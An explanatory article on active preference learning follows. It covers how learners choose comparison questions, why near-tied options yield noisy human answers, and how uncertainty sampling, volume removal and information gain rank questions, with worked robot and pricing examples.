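# Choosing informative questions when people answer the informative ones badly

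## How a learner chooses which question to ask

Active preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system works out what a person wants by asking questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers. Usually the system asks which of two options the person prefers, such as two paths for a robot arm, two summaries of an article or two replies to the same message. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of human judgements on language models' replies. Somebody asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second reply.

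Designers like comparisons because picking the better of two replies takes much less work than writing an ideal one, and because scoring options one at a time requires a person to keep the same standard throughout. Comparisons still take time, and a system can usually choose from far more of them than anyone could answer. In the simulated tests in *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a robot learner chose from 500,000 candidate comparisons, while each person in the user study answered 30.

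In active learning, the system chooses its questions instead of taking them at random. It scores every candidate question with a formula, called a selection rule, and asks the one with the highest score. It normally plans only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence would take too much computation. Researchers call whoever answers the questions the "oracle", and a "noisy oracle" is one who sometimes answers wrongly.

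### From answers to values

The learner assumes that the person attaches a value to every option and that nobody can observe these values directly. In robotics, the value is often a weighted sum of features. For a robot that clears plates from a table, the features might be its speed and its distance from obstacles, and the weights represent how much the person cares about each. The learner can then learn the person's values by learning the weights.

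Since many sets of weights are possible, the learner keeps a probability for each. After an answer it revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(values | answer) ∝ P(answer | values) × P(values)

For each candidate set of values, the learner works out how likely the answer would have been if that candidate were true, and multiplies this by the candidate's earlier probability. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This raises the probability of candidates that made the answer likely and lowers that of the others.

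The middle term requires an answer model, an assumption about how people with given values respond. Nearly everyone uses the logistic model, also known as Bradley-Terry:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of A − value of B)))

Liu and colleagues point out that only the difference between the two values matters, so comparisons can never show whether a person likes both options or dislikes both. The unit of value also has no meaning of its own; a gap of 2 means only that people choose the better option 88% of the time.

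| Value gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Chance of choosing the worse option | Entropy of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 0.4 | 60% | 40% | 0.97 bit |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.53 bit |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 0.13 bit |

Suppose the robot believes the person likes either slow or fast movement, with equal probability. It shows one slow and one fast movement, and the one the person prefers is worth 2 more to them than the other. If the person picks the slow one, the probability that they like slow movement rises from 50% to 88%, and a second independent choice of slow raises it to 98%. If the difference in value is only 0.4, the first answer raises the probability to just 60%, and the robot needs five such answers in a row to reach 88%.

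The last column of the table uses entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability. For an event with two outcomes, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bit, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. Entropy also measures the learner's uncertainty about the person. If there are 1,000 equally likely possibilities, the entropy is log₂ 1,000, or just under 10 bits.

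### Halving the range

Bıyık and colleagues use the household robot to show how a sensible rule can produce a useless question. The robot wants to learn how fast to move and starts with every speed between 0 and 10 m/s equally likely. For simplicity, assume the person has one ideal speed and prefers whichever option is closer to it. A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s then shows whether the ideal is above or below 5 m/s, which rules out half the range. Each later question halves what is left. After ten correct answers, the remaining range is 10/1,024, or about 0.01 m/s wide. No other plan could do much better, since each answer provides at most one bit and narrowing the range to 0.01 m/s takes almost ten.

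A learner that chooses questions this way needs far fewer than one that draws them at random. *Activized Learning* (2011) includes a standard result that, for finding a threshold on a line, log₂(m) + 1 chosen questions match the accuracy of m random ones. For example, 11 chosen questions match 1,024 random ones.

But a pair of 4.9 and 5.1 m/s also splits the range at 5, so a rule based only on the split, such as volume removal (which asks the question expected to rule out the most hypotheses), can choose it. Nobody can see the difference between those two movements, so a person whose ideal is 2 m/s would have to guess. A wrong guess would limit the robot's search to the upper half of the range, and it would settle on 5 m/s even if every later answer were correct. In this case the remedy is easy, because comparing 2.5 with 7.5 m/s splits the range at the same point and the person can tell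 those speeds apart.

The remedy works for only the first few questions. Suppose the person cannot tell two speeds apart when they differ by less than 0.5 m/s (an invented figure). If the robot always offers the middles of the two halves of the remaining range, its options are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 m/s apart in the first four questions, but only 0.31 m/s apart in the fifth. If it offers the two ends of the range instead, the fifth question is also usable. The person can therefore answer only the first four or five of the ten questions reliably, which narrows the ideal speed to a range of about 0.6 or 0.3 m/s, respectively.

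Moving the options further apart makes them easier to tell apart, but choosing between them can still be hard. Suppose the robot has narrowed the person's ideal speed to a 0.31 m/s range centred on 5.2 m/s, and it offers 4.2 and 6.2. Both options miss the ideal by about 1 m/s, and the person has to judge which is closer when the two misses differ by at most 0.31 m/s. Late in learning, the remaining hypotheses resemble one another, so a question on which they disagree has to be close to a tie under each of them. Good questions therefore tend to get harder as learning proceeds.

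Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, study the general problem of locating a threshold when the answerer errs more often close to it. They assume this pattern of error because it fits intuition. In their model, the chance of error at distance d from the threshold is at most ½(1 − C·d^β), where C and β are constants that describe the answerer, so an answer close to the threshold may be no better than a coin toss. With perfect answers, doubling the precision takes one extra question. If the answerer errs in this way with β = 1 and always gives an answer, the bound they discuss grows with the square of the precision, so doubling the precision takes about four times as many questions, ignoring slower-growing factors.

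### Two reasons why an answer is hard to predict

A learner may fail to predict a person's answer because it does not know their values. If the person knows exactly what to say, the answer is worth having. The learner may also fail because the person hardly knows how to answer, in which case even complete knowledge of their values would not make the answer predictable. *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier, 2019) distinguishes the two cases using the statistical terms epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which it cannot.

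In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) separate uncertainty about a person's values from randomness in the person's answers. They take the entropy of the answer given what the learner currently knows and subtract the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew the person's values. The difference is the information the answer is expected to carry about those values.

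The robot that gives equal odds to "likes it slow" and "likes it fast" expects each answer half of the time, whatever the size of the value gap, so the entropy of the answer is always one bit. At a gap of 4, the person's own unpredictability accounts for 0.13 of that bit, and the answer carries 0.87 bits about their values. The answer carries 0.47 bits at a gap of 2, only 0.03 at 0.4, and none at 0. A rule that uses only the entropy of the answer gives these four questions the same score. Uncertainty sampling, which asks the question whose answer the learner can least predict, is such a rule. Houlsby and colleagues cite toy demonstrations in which this kind of rule kept returning to points near the boundary or to places where the answers were noisy.

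Several working designs for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on a reward model learned from people's judgements, make a related mistake. They keep a group of reward models and ask about the pair for which the models' average entropy is highest. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that this average measures the randomness of the human answer. Under the logistic model, choosing the pair with the highest average therefore selects pairs whose values lie closest together, which are the hardest to answer.

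### Alike options, balanced options and exotic questions

A near-tie is a comparison between two options that the person values almost equally. Sometimes the options are very similar, such as speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, and the learner can often replace the pair with another that tests the same thing with a visible difference. Other near-ties have balanced options, which differ plainly but whose advantages cancel out for this person. Making balanced options more different does not solve the problem.

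*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) illustrates the second difficulty with phone plans. Plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. A customer can see at a glance that it is worse than a plan at $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte. Comparing it with a plan at $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte is harder, because the customer has to weigh a higher fixed fee against a lower charge for use. For someone who uses about 11.4 gigabytes a month, both alternatives save about $11.30, so the logistic model predicts equally reliable choices in both comparisons, which seems unlikely. For someone who uses 7.4 gigabytes, the second comparison is between two very different plans that cost about the same.

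In their own model, the ease of a comparison depends on the difference in value between the options divided by the distance between their features. For the same difference in value, similar options are therefore easier to compare. Their experiments support this. People contradicted themselves more often when a choice involved heavier trade-offs, and near-indifference between the options could not fully explain this.

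Balanced options matter so much here because the standard mathematics rates them as highly informative. Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much one comparison adds to the precision of the estimated weights under the logistic model. This amount grows with the difference between the options' features and with the product of the two choice probabilities, which is largest at a tie. For the same difference in features, a tie adds about fourteen times as much as a comparison with a value gap of 4. A balanced pair therefore scores very well on this measure, while an alike pair scores badly because its features differ little.

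The logistic model can also overestimate how well people compare options that lie far apart. A common version sets the value of an option by its squared distance from the person's ideal. For an ideal speed of 5.1 m/s, the value gap between 4 and 6 m/s is then 0.4, and the gap between 0 and 10 m/s is 2. The model predicts that the person will choose correctly 60% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, even though the second choice is between a robot that stands still and one that sprints. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, note that this version favours widely separated pairs, and they replace it with one in which answers are most reliable at a middle distance. They argue that people lack common ground for comparing items that are too dissimilar. This is a premise of their model, so it needs support from studies of real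 answers.

A sprinting robot in a kitchen is also an example of an exotic question, one about a case far from anything the person has experienced or judged before. Such questions arise unintentionally. A system behaves badly early in its training, and a learner that builds comparisons from that behaviour may ask people to compare a very bad attempt with an irrelevant one, as Kaufmann and colleagues describe. The answers may also suffer from more than random error. The same survey reports psychological research showing that people often construct their preferences as they are asked about them, so the wording, order and method of questioning all shape the answer. Repeating a near-tie many times can average out careless slips, but if a person has no settled view of an unfamiliar case, repetition may only reproduce the effect of the wording.

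Choosing questions by expected information may send people the questions they answer worst. Bıyık and colleagues accept this for volume removal but deny it for information gain, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the person's values, because that rule subtracts the person's own unpredictability before it ranks the questions. However, the rule subtracts only the unpredictability that the answer model predicts. Bıyık and colleagues say their approach is only as good as their model of the human, and they used a logistic model. Robotics researchers still combine information gain with a logistic model. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does so with a Bradley-Terry model, though it adds a term for features that a person may overlook. If people answer trade-offs or unfamiliar cases less reliably than the logistic model predicts, information gain will overrate those questions.

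## Deciding how exactly the preferences must be known

Suppose a computer assistant can spend a client's money to save the client's time, for example by booking a direct flight or hiring a cleaner. The client values an hour of free time at $20, but the assistant has to estimate this figure. Before choosing a rule for selecting questions, the assistant's designer has to decide how close to $20 the estimate must be.

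The strictest goal is to learn the value itself, say to within 50 cents. A weaker goal is to put every pair of options in a given set in the right order. Suppose the assistant will only ever meet offers to save an hour for $5, $12, $35 or $60, and has to compare each with keeping the money. Any estimate between $12 and $35 gets all four right, so the assistant doesn't need to ask the client about prices near $20. If a $19 offer is added, the estimate has to lie between $19 and $35, and the assistant has to settle a near-tie. The weakest goal is only to decide well. Declining the $19 offer is then a tolerable mistake, because it costs the client only $1.

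### Exact values

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the strongest argument that learning exact values requires near-ties. They study a learner that asks no questions and only watches somebody decide. Their running example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack without knowing whether the patient is having one. A single number, c, between 0 and 1, describes the trade-off between the doctor's two possible mistakes. A needless treatment has a loss of c, and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c.

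For a patient whose probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)·c and not treating has an expected loss of q·(1 − c), so treating is better whenever q is above c. A doctor with c = 0.1 considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment, and treats everyone whose probability is above 10%. From observing this doctor treat a patient at 12% and send another home at 8%, the learner can infer that c lies between 0.08 and 0.12.

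To find c to within a margin e, the learner has to see one case just above the threshold and one just below it, each no further away than e. Let p be the density of cases near the threshold, so that a share p·e of all cases falls into each of these two windows. The chance that m cases all miss a given window is (1 − p·e)^m, which is at most exp(−p·e·m). If the learner may fail with probability δ, it can allow δ/2 for each window, and this gives the number of decisions that suffices:

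m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p·e)

If all probabilities of a heart attack are equally common (p = 1), the learner needs 369 decisions to find c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it needs 3,689. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can avoid this dependence on p and e. The minimum number of decisions they derive has the same form and is smaller only by a constant factor, about 13 at 95% confidence.

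When the facts of every case are certain, p is zero and the learner can't find out anything about c. All doctors treat a patient who is plainly having a heart attack and send home one who plainly is not, whatever their trade-off. In another of the examples, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, so the decision reveals nothing about how someone weighs freedom against public health. People would disagree about whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test result.

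The uncertainty here is about the facts, so an uncertain case need not be a hard decision. A patient with a 50% chance of a heart attack is a very uncertain case, but a doctor with c = 0.1 treats this patient without hesitation. The close decisions are about patients at 9% and 11%, and those decisions pin down c.

This seems to contradict work that favours easy questions. Laidlaw and Russell discuss two such methods in an appendix, one by Mindermann and colleagues and the other by Bıyık and colleagues, whose household robot appeared earlier. Laidlaw and Russell accept that decisions near the threshold are probably the hardest for people, but argue that a learner must still observe them to recover the preferences exactly. They conclude that there is a trade-off, because uncertain cases are harder for the person to decide but make the preferences easier to learn.

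The proof, however, assumes a person who applies one rule with perfect consistency, even if the rule is poor. The doctor may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. The learner needs no more decisions than before if it has this information, but without it the number can grow with 1/e² instead of 1/e. In either case, the doctor never treats one patient at 11% and sends home another at 11%. Laidlaw and Russell avoid models with random errors partly because no doctor would randomly turn away patients who are clearly having heart attacks. This objection is good for clear cases but weaker for patients near the threshold.

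When people make random errors, their answers to near-ties become less reliable, but easy questions become more informative because how often people make mistakes now depends on the value gap. Under the logistic model, someone who picks the better option 88% of the time must have a value gap of 2. A learner that relies on this model can therefore measure the gap without asking about near-ties, though it needs about 2.4 times as many answers at a gap of 2 as at a tie.

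It also depends on the model being right about rare mistakes. At a gap of 4, the logistic model predicts the worse choice 1.8% of the time. If careless clicks raise that to 4%, the learner will infer a gap of 3.2. So near-ties are strictly necessary only for a learner that doesn't rely on the exact shape of the answer curve. There is good reason not to rely on it, but the learner then depends on the answers that people find hardest to give.

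### What precision costs

The price of those answers depends on how fast errors rise towards the threshold. If they do not rise at all, precision is cheap. Castro, Kalish and colleagues, in *Human Active Learning*, describe a learner that looks for a threshold on a line when each answer is wrong with the same probability ε, wherever the question falls. The learner always asks about the point that splits its current beliefs in half. For a slightly modified version of this procedure, the expected error after n answers is at most

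2 · (½ + √(ε(1 − ε)))^(n/2)

This bound halves every 6 questions if 10% of the answers are wrong, every 13 if 20% are wrong, and every 137 if 40% are wrong. If questions are drawn at random, the error can shrink no faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions asked, so each halving requires about doubling n.

The jump between 20% and 40% is worrying because the error rate at a near-tie approaches 50%. Castro and colleagues chose a constant error rate because it makes the advantage of active learning dramatic, but they say in a footnote that it may be more natural for errors to become rarer away from the threshold. Their own materials suggest why, since they used computer-generated shapes that ranged from spiky to smooth on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pilot study found that the smallest difference people could notice was about 0.06. Only about seventeen such steps fit on the scale, so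 repeatedly halving the range would reach this limit after four questions, much as it did with the robot's speeds.

Yan and colleagues' model allows for this through a noise exponent, β, which describes how quickly answers become reliable as the question moves away from the threshold. At β = 0 the error rate is the same everywhere. At β = 1 the person's advantage over a coin toss grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, and at β = 2 the answers stay close to a coin toss over a wider range around it.

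A short calculation gives the price. At distance e, the person's advantage over a coin toss is proportional to e^β. Detecting a bias of size s in a coin takes about 1/s² tosses, so a learner that asks at this distance needs about 1/e^(2β) answers. A learner that draws its questions at random places only a share e of them this close to the threshold, and needs about 1/e^(2β + 1). Ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, making the estimate ten times as precise has these costs:

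| Noise exponent β | Chosen questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a fixed number more | 10 times as many |
| ½ | 10 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 1 | 100 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 2 | 10,000 times as many | 100,000 times as many |

Choosing the questions helps in every row, but it hardly matters at β = 2, because no client will answer 10,000 times as many questions. The logistic model belongs in the β = 1 row because, near a tie, the person's advantage over a coin toss is about a quarter of the value gap. For the computer assistant, reducing the error from $5 to 50 cents would therefore take about 100 times as many answers.

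The last column assumes that the learner gets nothing useful from questions far from the threshold. If the designer trusts the whole logistic curve, the learner can use those questions too, and asking questions at random then also takes only about 100 times as many answers to get ten times the precision. Choosing questions would still reduce the number of answers needed, but only by a constant factor. Active learning can therefore save more answers when the designer trusts the answer model less.

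### The right order of every pair

Reward models are mostly used for ranking, so exact weights may be unnecessary. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) aim to predict the preferred reply in every pair of a given pool, with high probability and from as few answers as possible. They consider finding only the best reply to each prompt too weak a goal. A model that picks the best of three replies may still confuse the second with the third, and they argue that a reward model has to capture such differences.

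Their argument starts from the learner's confidence interval for the value gap of each pair. Suppose the learner estimates one gap at 3, give or take 2, and another at 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first interval runs from 1 to 5, so the person's preference is already clear. The second runs from −0.3 to 0.7, which includes zero, so either reply could be the preferred one. Many existing methods would still ask about the first pair because its interval is wider. Zhao and Jun's simpler rule scores each pair by the half-width of its interval minus the size of its estimated gap. The scores are −1 and 0.3, so the rule selects the second pair.

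They also work out the best possible mix of questions for a learner that already knows the true values, as an ideal for real methods to approach. For a given mix, they take each pair in the pool and calculate

(uncertainty about the pair's value gap) / (size of the pair's value gap)

The best mix makes the largest of these ratios as small as possible. Because the value gap is in the denominator, a pair with a gap of 0.1 needs an interval ten times as narrow as a pair with a gap of 1. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so, other things being equal, this takes 100 times as many answers. An exact tie would take infinitely many, and Zhao and Jun assume the pool contains no ties. A real learner does not know the gaps, so their full method works in rounds. In each round it estimates the gaps, drops the pairs whose order it has settled, and aims for more precision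 on the rest.

Zhao and Jun calculate the benefit for a simple case with d pairs, each of which tests a different weight. All the gaps are 1 except the last, which is a small number g. A rule based only on the width of the intervals spreads its questions almost evenly and needs about d/g² of them. Their rule stops asking about the easy pairs once they are settled, and needs about d + 1/g². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the first rule needs 10,000 questions and theirs needs 200, half of which go to the near-tie.

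A learner can sometimes settle a near-tie by asking about a different pair. When the value is a weighted sum of features, an answer about one pair also narrows the intervals of other pairs with the same features. Zhao and Jun simulated 60 easy pairs, with gaps between 0.61 and 1, and 40 hard pairs, with gaps between about 0.045 and 0.09. The two options in each hard pair were similar, and their features differed in much the same direction from one hard pair to the next. A learner using uncertainty sampling ignored what pairs reveal about each other and concentrated on the hard ones, so it learned little about the other features and left the order of many easy pairs unsettled. It did much worse than learners using any other method, including random questions, while Zhao and Jun's method settled the most pairs.

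A computer generated the labels in that simulation, and the comparison used 10,048 and 20,000 of them for only 100 pairs. Under the logistic model, a person choosing between options this close picks the better one between 51% and 52% of the time. Someone who asked only about one such pair would need roughly 2,000 to 8,000 answers to be reasonably sure which option is better.

A test with human labels used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, a collection of people's choices between two chatbot replies. The learner trained a simple reward model on text features from Gemma 2, a language model, and requested labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the simpler rule predicted held-out choices better than random questions and four other selection rules did. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but nearly caught up. This counts in favour of asking about near-ties, since the labels contained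 whatever mistakes people really make on them. But each pair had only one label, recorded before the experiment began, so the annotators never had to answer batch after batch of close questions selected by an algorithm.

In a second test, the trained reward models each picked the best of eight replies to 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models, rather than people, then judged the picks. The results favoured Zhao and Jun's rule over all five alternatives, although some differences were within the margin of error. The results do not show how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

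The theory assumes that answers follow the model at every gap, and this assumption matters most at near-ties. However small the gap, the person must choose the better option more than half the time, so that errors average out over enough answers. Suppose the true gap is 0.09, which gives the better reply 52% of the choices. If undecided people tend to pick the longer reply, and this lowers the better reply's share by three percentage points, it gets only 49%. Further answers will then make the learner more certain of the wrong order. At a gap of 2, the same habit would lower the share from 88% to 85% and do little harm. The extra inconsistency that Shubatt and Yang found in heavy trade-offs also casts some doubt on the assumption.

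### Only a good decision

If only the current decision matters, asking about a near-tie between options hardly seems worthwhile. A question is valuable only insofar as its answer improves what the system does, so it has no value if the answer could not change the decision. In a near-tie, the answer could at most lead the system to a slightly better option.

If the system carries out whatever the person picks, the expected loss is the value gap between the options multiplied by the chance that the person picks the worse one. Under the logistic model, this loss is 0 at an exact tie, 0.16 at a gap of 0.4, 0.24 at a gap of 2 and 0.07 at a gap of 4. It peaks at 0.28 when the gap is about 1.3. People make most of their mistakes at near-ties, but each of those mistakes loses so little value that middling gaps produce a larger expected loss.

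This reasoning holds as long as the answer affects only one choice. But the computer assistant applies the answer to everything it buys later, so a near-tie can be valuable as a measurement even though the choice itself hardly matters. When the client is indifferent between an hour and $20, the assistant learns a rate of $20 an hour. Suppose it mistakenly believes that an hour is worth $25. If it buys a single hour at $24, the client loses $4. If it signs a contract for 1,000 hours of help at just under $25 an hour, the client pays nearly $25,000 for time that is worth $20,000 to them, and loses almost $5,000.

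The $5,000 is a worst case, because all 1,000 hours are priced at the far end of the range where the assistant is mistaken. If it instead receives 1,000 separate one-hour offers at prices spread evenly between $0 and $40, only one in eight falls between $20 and $25. The client loses an average of $2.50 on each of those, or about $313 in total. Halving the error to $2.50 cuts the total loss to a quarter of that, about $78, because half as many offers fall in the range where the assistant is mistaken and the average loss on each is half as large.

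Laidlaw and Russell show that the density of cases near the threshold determines how quickly a learner can find the threshold by watching. That density also determines how much an error matters. Where few cases arise near the threshold, the learner cannot find it precisely, but it seldom needs to. This may not hold when the system learns in one setting and acts in another. Suppose an assistant has only watched its client accept offers at $5 and refuse them at $60. If it then moves to a city where all help costs $23 an hour, it may not know whether the client would accept.

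Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) develop a method for this situation in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. They object that information gain treats every uncertain weight as equally important. Some weights affect only a few of the options the system will compare, and many different sets of weights lead to the same best option. Questions that distinguish between such sets take up the person's time without changing which option the system chooses.

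They discuss an earlier remedy by Wilde, Kulić and Smith, who wanted only to find the best path for a robot. Their method looks for two plausible sets of values where mistaking one for the other would lead to a much worse path, then asks the person to choose between the best path under each. For the assistant, the two sets might be rates of $10 and $40 an hour, and the client would choose between a month with hardly any paid help and a month with a great deal of it. If either rate is right, the value gap is large and the client can answer easily. But a client whose true rate lies between the two may find both months about equally good, so even this method can produce near-ties. It also has to compute the best path for any set of values, which is often impractical.

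Ellis and colleagues replace this search with a score that the designer adapts by choosing a measure of agreement between two sets of values. The measure might be how well one set predicts the choices the other would make in the setting where the system will work, or how similarly the two rank a list of options. The learner draws many pairs of value sets from its current beliefs. For each candidate question, it estimates how closely two such sets would agree, on average, after the person answers, and it asks the question with the highest expected agreement. Two sets of values that lead to the same behaviour already agree, so the learner gains nothing by separating them. Information gain is the special case in which the measure rewards only certainty about the weights.

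They compared the method with information gain in three simulated tasks, in each of which the learner had to apply what it learned in one setting to another. In the first, it had to find 15 weights, and ten of the features had a different distribution in the new setting. In the second, it learned where a feeding robot should hold the spoon with one model of robot arm, then applied this to a different model. In the third, it learned standards of writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applied them to a philosophy forum. Their method did better in all three, and they report improvements of up to 85%.

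Ellis and colleagues used real forum comments but simulated the preferences, generating 50 random sets of weights to stand for different views of good writing. In all three tasks, they produced the answers with a logistic-type model, tuned so that about 95% of the answers agreed with the true values. Because the answers were simulated, the results show that a learner can ask fewer questions by ignoring differences that do not affect behaviour, but not that people find the remaining questions easier.

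The savings also depend on which cases the designer chooses to represent the setting where the system will work. If the designer lists only offers below $15 and above $25, a client with a rate of $16 and one with a rate of $24 make identical choices, so the method assigns no value to telling them apart. But in the city where help costs $23 an hour, the first client should refuse every offer and the second should accept them all.

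## Choosing the rule that ranks questions

Once the designer has decided how accurately the system must learn a person's values, the system needs a selection rule to score candidate questions. Some rules lead to near-ties much more often than others, and a small example with the household robot shows most of the differences.

The robot considers two hypotheses equally likely: the person likes slow movement, or the person likes fast movement. It can ask one of three questions, each with a first and a second option.

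- Question A compares two speeds that are almost the same. Someone who likes slow movement picks the first option with a chance of 0.52, and someone who likes fast movement picks it with a chance of 0.48.
- Question B compares a slow movement with a fast one. The chances are 0.90 and 0.10.
- Question C compares putting a plate away with dropping it. The chance is 0.95 under both hypotheses.

If the person answers "first" to B, the probability that they like slow movement rises from 50% to 90%. The same answer to A raises it to only 52%, and the same answer to C leaves it at 50%. The robot would need about 565 answers to A, on average, to become 90% sure of one hypothesis, even if the person's errors were independent. B is the best question, but several common rules give A the same score as B.

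### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling scores a question by the entropy of the answer, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Here p is the chance that the person answers "first", averaged over everything the robot currently considers possible.

For A, p is the average of 0.52 and 0.48, and for B it is the average of 0.90 and 0.10. Both averages are 0.5, so both questions score 1 bit. C scores 0.29 bits.

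In a large pool, near-ties often score highest, although nothing in the formula favours them over good questions. B reaches 50% only because the two hypotheses happen to balance, whereas a pair of similar options stays close to 50% whatever the robot believes. If people who like fast movement picked the first option in B with a chance of 0.12 instead of 0.10, p would be 0.51 and the score 0.9997. The robot would then ask A, although the answer to B would still give 0.50 bits of information about the person and the answer to A only 0.001.

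The rule makes sense when every answer is equally noisy, because the noise then adds the same amount to every question's score and does not affect the ranking. Houlsby and colleagues trace the rule to a method for numerical measurements whose random error is the same everywhere. Comparisons don't meet this condition, because the answer becomes more random as the two values being compared get closer.

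Their experiments show how much the condition matters. Uncertainty sampling did poorly on artificial data with a block of noisy points along the boundary between two classes. It matched information gain on artificial data without noise and on several real data sets. They take the match on real data as a sign that those sets contain little noise. Three of their data sets tested preference learning, but they built these from numerical data, so the results don't show how people err.

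### Volume removal and the case of identical options

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used volume removal to teach a simulated car to drive from people's comparisons. Volume removal measures how much probability the hypotheses lose when the learner applies Bayes' rule to an answer, before it rescales the total to one.

Let P(q) be the average chance of answer q over all hypotheses. If the person gives that answer, a share 1 − P(q) of the weight disappears. The expected loss is therefore

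volume removed = Σ P(q) · (1 − P(q)) = 1 − Σ P(q)²

where the sum runs over the possible answers. With two options this is 2p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls steadily on either side. The entropy of the answer has the same peak and falls in the same way. For questions with two options, the two rules therefore put any pool of candidates in exactly the same order.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under volume removal. The proof takes a few lines:

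1. For any p, p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2(p − ½)², which is never less than ½.
2. The volume removed is 1 minus this sum, so it can never exceed ½.
3. If the options are identical, every hypothesis gives each answer a chance of ½. So p = ½, and the volume removed is exactly ½.

With K options the same argument gives a maximum of 1 − 1/K, and K identical options reach it.

When the person answers a question whose options are identical, every hypothesis loses half of its weight. Rescaling then restores that weight, so the robot's beliefs don't change. Question B also reaches the maximum of ½, so volume removal ranks questions with identical options level with good questions.

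Volume removal has nevertheless worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the search, which often stops at one of the score's many local peaks before it finds a pair of identical options. The question at that peak may well be informative, so a better search procedure could make the robot learn more slowly.

The theorem also requires an answer model whose probabilities add up to one. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) replaces the logistic curve with an approximation to speed up computation. The approximation gives an answer a value of 1 whenever the hypothesis favours that answer or is indifferent. With identical options, both answers would get a value of 1, no hypothesis would lose any weight, and volume removal would rank the question last. The fault therefore comes from combining volume removal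 with an answer model whose probabilities add up to one. The paper nevertheless uses information gain instead of volume removal because of the failures found in 2019.

### Information gain

There are two ways to write information gain:

information gain = H(values) − average H(values | answer)

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer | values)

H stands for entropy. The two lines always give the same number, and Houlsby and colleagues recommend the second because it is much easier to compute. With 500,000 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, the first line requires updating the learner's beliefs a million times to choose one question, while the second uses only its current beliefs.

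Bıyık and colleagues read the second line as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own. For the three questions the figures are:

| Question | Chance of "first" if slow | Chance of "first" if fast | Volume removed | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
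| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

A question with identical options has zero information gain, the lowest possible value. A question also scores low if its options are nearly tied under every hypothesis, so ranking by information gain avoids such questions if the pool contains better ones.

Information gain can favor the harder of two questions. Suppose one question has chances of 0.99 and 0.50, so that half of the people the robot considers possible would answer at random. Its information gain is 0.28 bits. Another question has chances of 0.99 and 0.90. Anyone could answer it easily, but its information gain is only 0.03 bits, so the rule selects the first. Bıyık and colleagues say that information gain produces easy questions without an extra term for ease. That is untrue in this example, and they themselves suggest giving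 the person's uncertainty more weight if a designer wants easier questions.

Information gain also has a weaker guarantee than the 2019 paper claimed. Like the other rules, it plans one question ahead, and that paper stated a limit on how much worse this could be than the best possible sequence of questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper, gives no such limit. A proof would require that earlier answers never raise a question's value, and information gain does not always meet this condition. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but it concerns the weight lost before rescaling, so the 2020 paper concludes that it reveals little about how well the robot learns.

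The rule also has to be fast enough to use with a person waiting. In one of the 2020 experiments, which used volume removal, the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several of the 15 participants complained. Information gain needs about the same amount of computation. Biyik and colleagues save time by selecting several questions at once. Similar questions have similar scores, so a batch of the highest-scoring questions may contain many versions of one question. To avoid this, their method also rewards questions for differing from one another.

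### Disagreement among several models

Large neural networks make it impractical to keep a probability for every possible set of values. Designers often train several reward models from different random starting points instead, and treat the differences between them as a measure of uncertainty. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, let the models vote. If a share f of them predicts that the person will prefer the first option, the score is

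f(1 − f)

which is highest when the vote is evenly split.

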